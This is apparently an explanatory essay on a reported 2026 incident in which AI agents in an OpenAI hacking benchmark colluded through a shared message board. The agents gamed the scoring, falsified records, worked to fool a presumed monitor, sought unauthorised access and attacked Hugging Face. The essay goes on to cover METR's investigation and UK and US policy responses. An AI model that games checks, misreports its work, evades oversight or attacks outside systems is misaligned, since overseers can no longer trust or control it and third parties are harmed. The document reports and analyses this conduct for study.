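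OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work separately, but on 8 July one of them set up a message board in a system they shared. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without completing the tasks. They believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for this, although OpenAI had not installed such a check, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. On 11 July about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task.

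The incident closely resembles the reward hacking that Bostrom and others had described to the White House in 2016. Like the cleaning robot that hides the mess, the agents at OpenAI tried to make a failed task look successful. About 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications. The agents also sought access and resources that nobody had given them, as one would expect from Häggström's account of instrumental aims.

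Some agents' behavior fits his account less well. They volunteered for experiments that could have ruined their own chances of passing, to get information for the others. Many had little to lose, because they had almost run out of time or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway.

None of this shows that an AI system with a lasting goal of its own will try to take power from people. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and where they gave a reason for wanting to alter their records, it was to deceive the scorer, not people. Activity fell sharply on 12 July after many of the test runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. OpenAI reported that agents later compromised more of OpenAI's systems, which METR did not investigate.

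METR's investigation had other limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, though they said these tools were often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has also reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

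Developers may be able to reduce such behaviour, but the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test inspired by the incident, in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while an earlier model went beyond it 48 percent of the time. In a different test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version of Astra carried out a simulated attack that nobody had requested in 29.2 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards.

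Emergency planners now have the kind of past case they lacked in 2021. About three days passed between the first message and the attack, which came from the developer's own test and hit an outside company. Planners could build a scenario from those facts and ask what would happen if the target were a hospital or a power company, but they would still have to judge how likely that was.

### What governments say now

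The UK government now takes superintelligence more seriously than White House officials did in 2016, when they wanted it to have little effect on policy. In a written answer on 17 December 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said the possible development of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament. She acknowledged considerable uncertainty and named loss of control among the risks the AI Security Institute studies.

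A House of Lords Library briefing quotes Ken McCallum, head of MI5, who warned in October 2025 of future AI systems that might evade human control. He said it would be "reckless to ignore" the potential for harm, though he was not predicting a Hollywood film. The briefing also reported that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control, though some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities needed to do so. Six months later, the agents at OpenAI evaded their developer's controls for several days.

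In a debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Lord Leong, did not agree to any of these requests. He said the government was preparing for the possibility of rapid progress, and pointed to the institute's tests of more than 30 advanced models and a research project on keeping AI under control, with up to £15 million to distribute.

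The UK's policies have changed less than its language. The 2016 White House report also favoured researching longer-term dangers while officials dealt with existing ones, though it proposed nothing as substantial as the institute. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for companies making the most powerful models, but the government had published no bill by January 2026. Lord Leong doubted that a single law could cover everything.

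The government has gone further on emergency planning by commissioning a RAND Europe study, published in July 2025, on how to prepare for a loss of control of AI. The researchers recommended a shared definition of such an event, criteria for detecting one, and procedures for reporting and containing it.

The White House has changed its position too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, like the disclosures officials requested in 2016.
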